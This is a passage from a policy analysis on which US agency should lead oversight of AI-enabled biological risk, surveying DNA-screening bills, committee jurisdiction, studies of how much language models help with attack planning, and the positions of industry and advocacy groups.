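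The next change of president will provide better evidence. Congress could ask GAO to count the staff, programs and unfinished tasks each office kept a year later. If a White House office with a statute and real budget power again lost most of its staff while similar units in departments survived, its supporters would have reason to prefer another placement. Those who want a department to lead would have reason to reconsider if its lead repeatedly needed White House help to get other agencies to act. Evidence could come sooner if the revived pandemic office tried to change another department's spending plan.

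### Promotion and oversight under one roof

The nuclear precedent and the NIH's record with risky research both suggest that an agency may be too lenient toward work it promotes. The 2024 Senate bill would nonetheless have told a single office both to put national security first and to keep the American AI industry dominant. Workshop participants thought that leadership in innovation and leadership in security should reinforce each other, although they also wanted rules that protected the public.

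Even NTI's independent agency would promote innovation in one sense, by helping researchers and companies build safety into their work. Supporters of separation object to an overseer that gets credit when an industry grows and blame when it slows down, but few would object to this kind of help.

Separate offices for funding and oversight within one department might be enough, and an outside panel could test whether they are. The panel would review a random sample of research proposals without knowing which ones the funding agency had cleared. If it wanted closer review of many projects the agency had cleared, defenders of the present arrangement should accept more separation. If the panel and the agency nearly always agreed, critics should be willing to leave both functions in the same department.

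AI models need a different test, because Commerce promotes the companies that build them but does not fund their research as the NIH funds biology. One useful sign would be Commerce promptly warning the public that a leading American model posed a biological danger, even though the warning would hurt sales. Outsiders cannot look for this sign while CAISI is under instructions not to publish its assessments, but an independent reviewer with access to the unpublished results could check whether officials had softened or delayed any findings.

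### The size and timing of the risk

People's views of the danger affect how long they will wait for the right institution. Someone who expects serious AI-enabled harm within two years has reason to prefer Commerce or the White House, which can start with existing staff. If the danger is large but further off, there is time to build a new agency. If it is small, the current division of responsibility may be good enough.

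The workshop produced conflicting views on how hard biological weapons are to make. Buchanan and colleagues list among its main conclusions that the technical barriers to biological weapons seem low, but participants in the session on terrorism thought that making a usable weapon would probably remain too hard for individuals and small apocalyptic groups, even with AI. They expected the threat of bioterrorism to stay relatively low for the foreseeable future and were more worried about accidents and natural pandemics. Nobody had a good explanation for why states and terrorists have so rarely used biological weapons.

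The federation's roundtable likewise concluded that many of the most serious paths to harm were still speculative. Chaudhry's paper cites a RAND exercise from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve mock attack plans compared with the internet alone. OpenAI found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4. These results come from old models, and Chaudhry notes that OpenAI later gave its o3 model a higher risk rating. The 2025 novice trial tested laboratory work instead of plans, but it did not settle the matter either.

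A larger trial with current models would provide direct evidence on this dispute, especially if it included people with some scientific training. If AI clearly and substantially improved participants' performance, that should persuade skeptics that the country needs a lead soon. A precisely estimated effect near zero, repeated with several generations of models, should persuade the most alarmed that they can take more time over the design. Neither result would apply much to state programs, which already employ experts, so supporters of a security lead would also need evidence about what AI adds to experts' work.

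Some measures are worth taking even though the risk is uncertain. DNA screening and faster detection would also help against dangers that do not involve AI, so people who disagree about the risk from chatbots can still support them.

### Competing bills and committees

Members of Congress have introduced at least ten proposals that bear on the question, counting companion and paired bills together. Each will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

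| Proposal | Agency it favors | Main job | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 (Cotton and Klobuchar) | Commerce, with a review by OSTP | Regulate DNA suppliers and study consolidation | In the Senate Commerce Committee since January 2026 |
| H.R. 10197 | Commerce, if sponsors merge it with S. 3741 as the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes | Secure DNA synthesis | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee since August 2026 |
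| H.R. 3029 (Salinas and McCormick) | NIST, in Commerce | Support voluntary standards for DNA screening | Reached the House floor in July 2026 |
| H.R. 9363 (Obernolte) | CAISI, in Commerce | Establish the testing center in law | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Commerce for rules, NSA for reviews | Require reviews of powerful models before release | Pending since November 2026 |
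| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy | Require developers to take part in testing | Pending since September 2025 |
| S. 501 (Budd and Markey) | HHS, especially ASPR | Write a health strategy for AI threats | In committee as of June 2026 |
| Preparedness renewal (Trahan and Dunn) | HHS | Renew emergency health powers | Pending since November 2026 |
| H.R. 10569/S. 5502 and H.R. 10568/S. 5522 | Homeland Security | Protect biotechnology and genetic data | Pending since September 2026 |
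| Biotechnology amendment (Bice) | A new White House office | Coordinate biotechnology policy | Offered to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 |

None of these proposals would make one official responsible for all AI-enabled biological risk. Commerce is given a role most often, but that role ranges from helping companies write voluntary standards to regulating them. Even members of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which called for consolidation, have introduced bills that spread the work. The National Law Review lists three commissioners, Senator Todd Young and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna, among the sponsors of the Homeland Security bills. Bice also wrote the amendment for a White House office. Small bills like these may pass sooner than a plan for a single agency, but each one gives another department a claim to part of the work.

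Committee boundaries also make agreement harder. Members of a committee usually know the agencies they oversee and gain influence when those agencies get new work. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's official title refers to DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce," a subject that House rules assign to that committee.

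The *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 3029, went to a different House committee, the Science Committee, which oversees NIST. The committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* recommends the bill as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation." The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, brought the bill to the House floor under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*). That procedure suits voluntary standards better than a disputed plan to move powers between departments.

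A statute that combined programs from HHS, Agriculture and Commerce into one agency would involve even more committees, because each department answers to its own. Hopkins lists congressional gridlock and limits on jurisdiction among the main challenges for DNA screening policy, a much smaller task than creating an agency.

### Agencies, presidents and industry

Agencies have reason to protect their programs, although they rarely say so in public. The December 2024 plan from HHS and Homeland Security would have left the programs in place. Officials may sincerely believe this works better, but their agencies would also lose staff and money if Congress moved the programs. Section 6 of S. 3741 would direct OSTP to prepare its plan with agency heads. The agency heads' knowledge would improve the plan, but they could also argue for leaving their own programs alone.

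Changes of administration make any agreement harder to keep. In March 2026, participants at the Livermore workshop saw much continuity in national biodefense strategy, since older strategies remained in force, but they described cuts to the agencies meant to carry them out. They welcomed bipartisan support for the biotechnology commission's recommendations but were concerned that the government had acted on so few. Elections can also remove a proposal's sponsors, as Romney's retirement did, or change which party controls the committees.

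Companies want different things depending on what they sell. Many DNA suppliers support binding rules because they already pay for screening and can lose orders to competitors that don't. Gammack, a member of the industry, asks Congress for national standards and real penalties in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He supports S. 3741 and worries that separate state rules, such as those in a California bill, would be difficult to administer and easy to avoid. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cites tests in which several American suppliers were willing to ship risky orders without checking the customer.

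OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* asks for rules that address the gravest risks without creating needless barriers for startups and researchers or locking today's industry structure into law. At Livermore, several participants said policymakers underestimate the cost of security requirements for young biotechnology companies, some of which see those requirements as a threat to their survival. Researchers fear delays and duplicate reviews. Exemptions for low-risk work could reduce these objections, but the lead would then need enough experts to decide who qualified.

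DNA screening has attracted broad support because people can agree on the task without agreeing on who should lead the rest of the work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised S. 3741 for setting standards that many leading American companies already meet. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes the bipartisan cooperation on the subject as rare in today's politics. ARI recounts that before S. 3741, Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Edward Markey proposed mandatory screening, and five Republicans and five Democrats signed a House letter urging the White House to act.

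Even this agreement has not yet produced a law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to combine their bills. It hopes the legislation will be enacted early in the next Congress, which would require the sponsors to reintroduce it.
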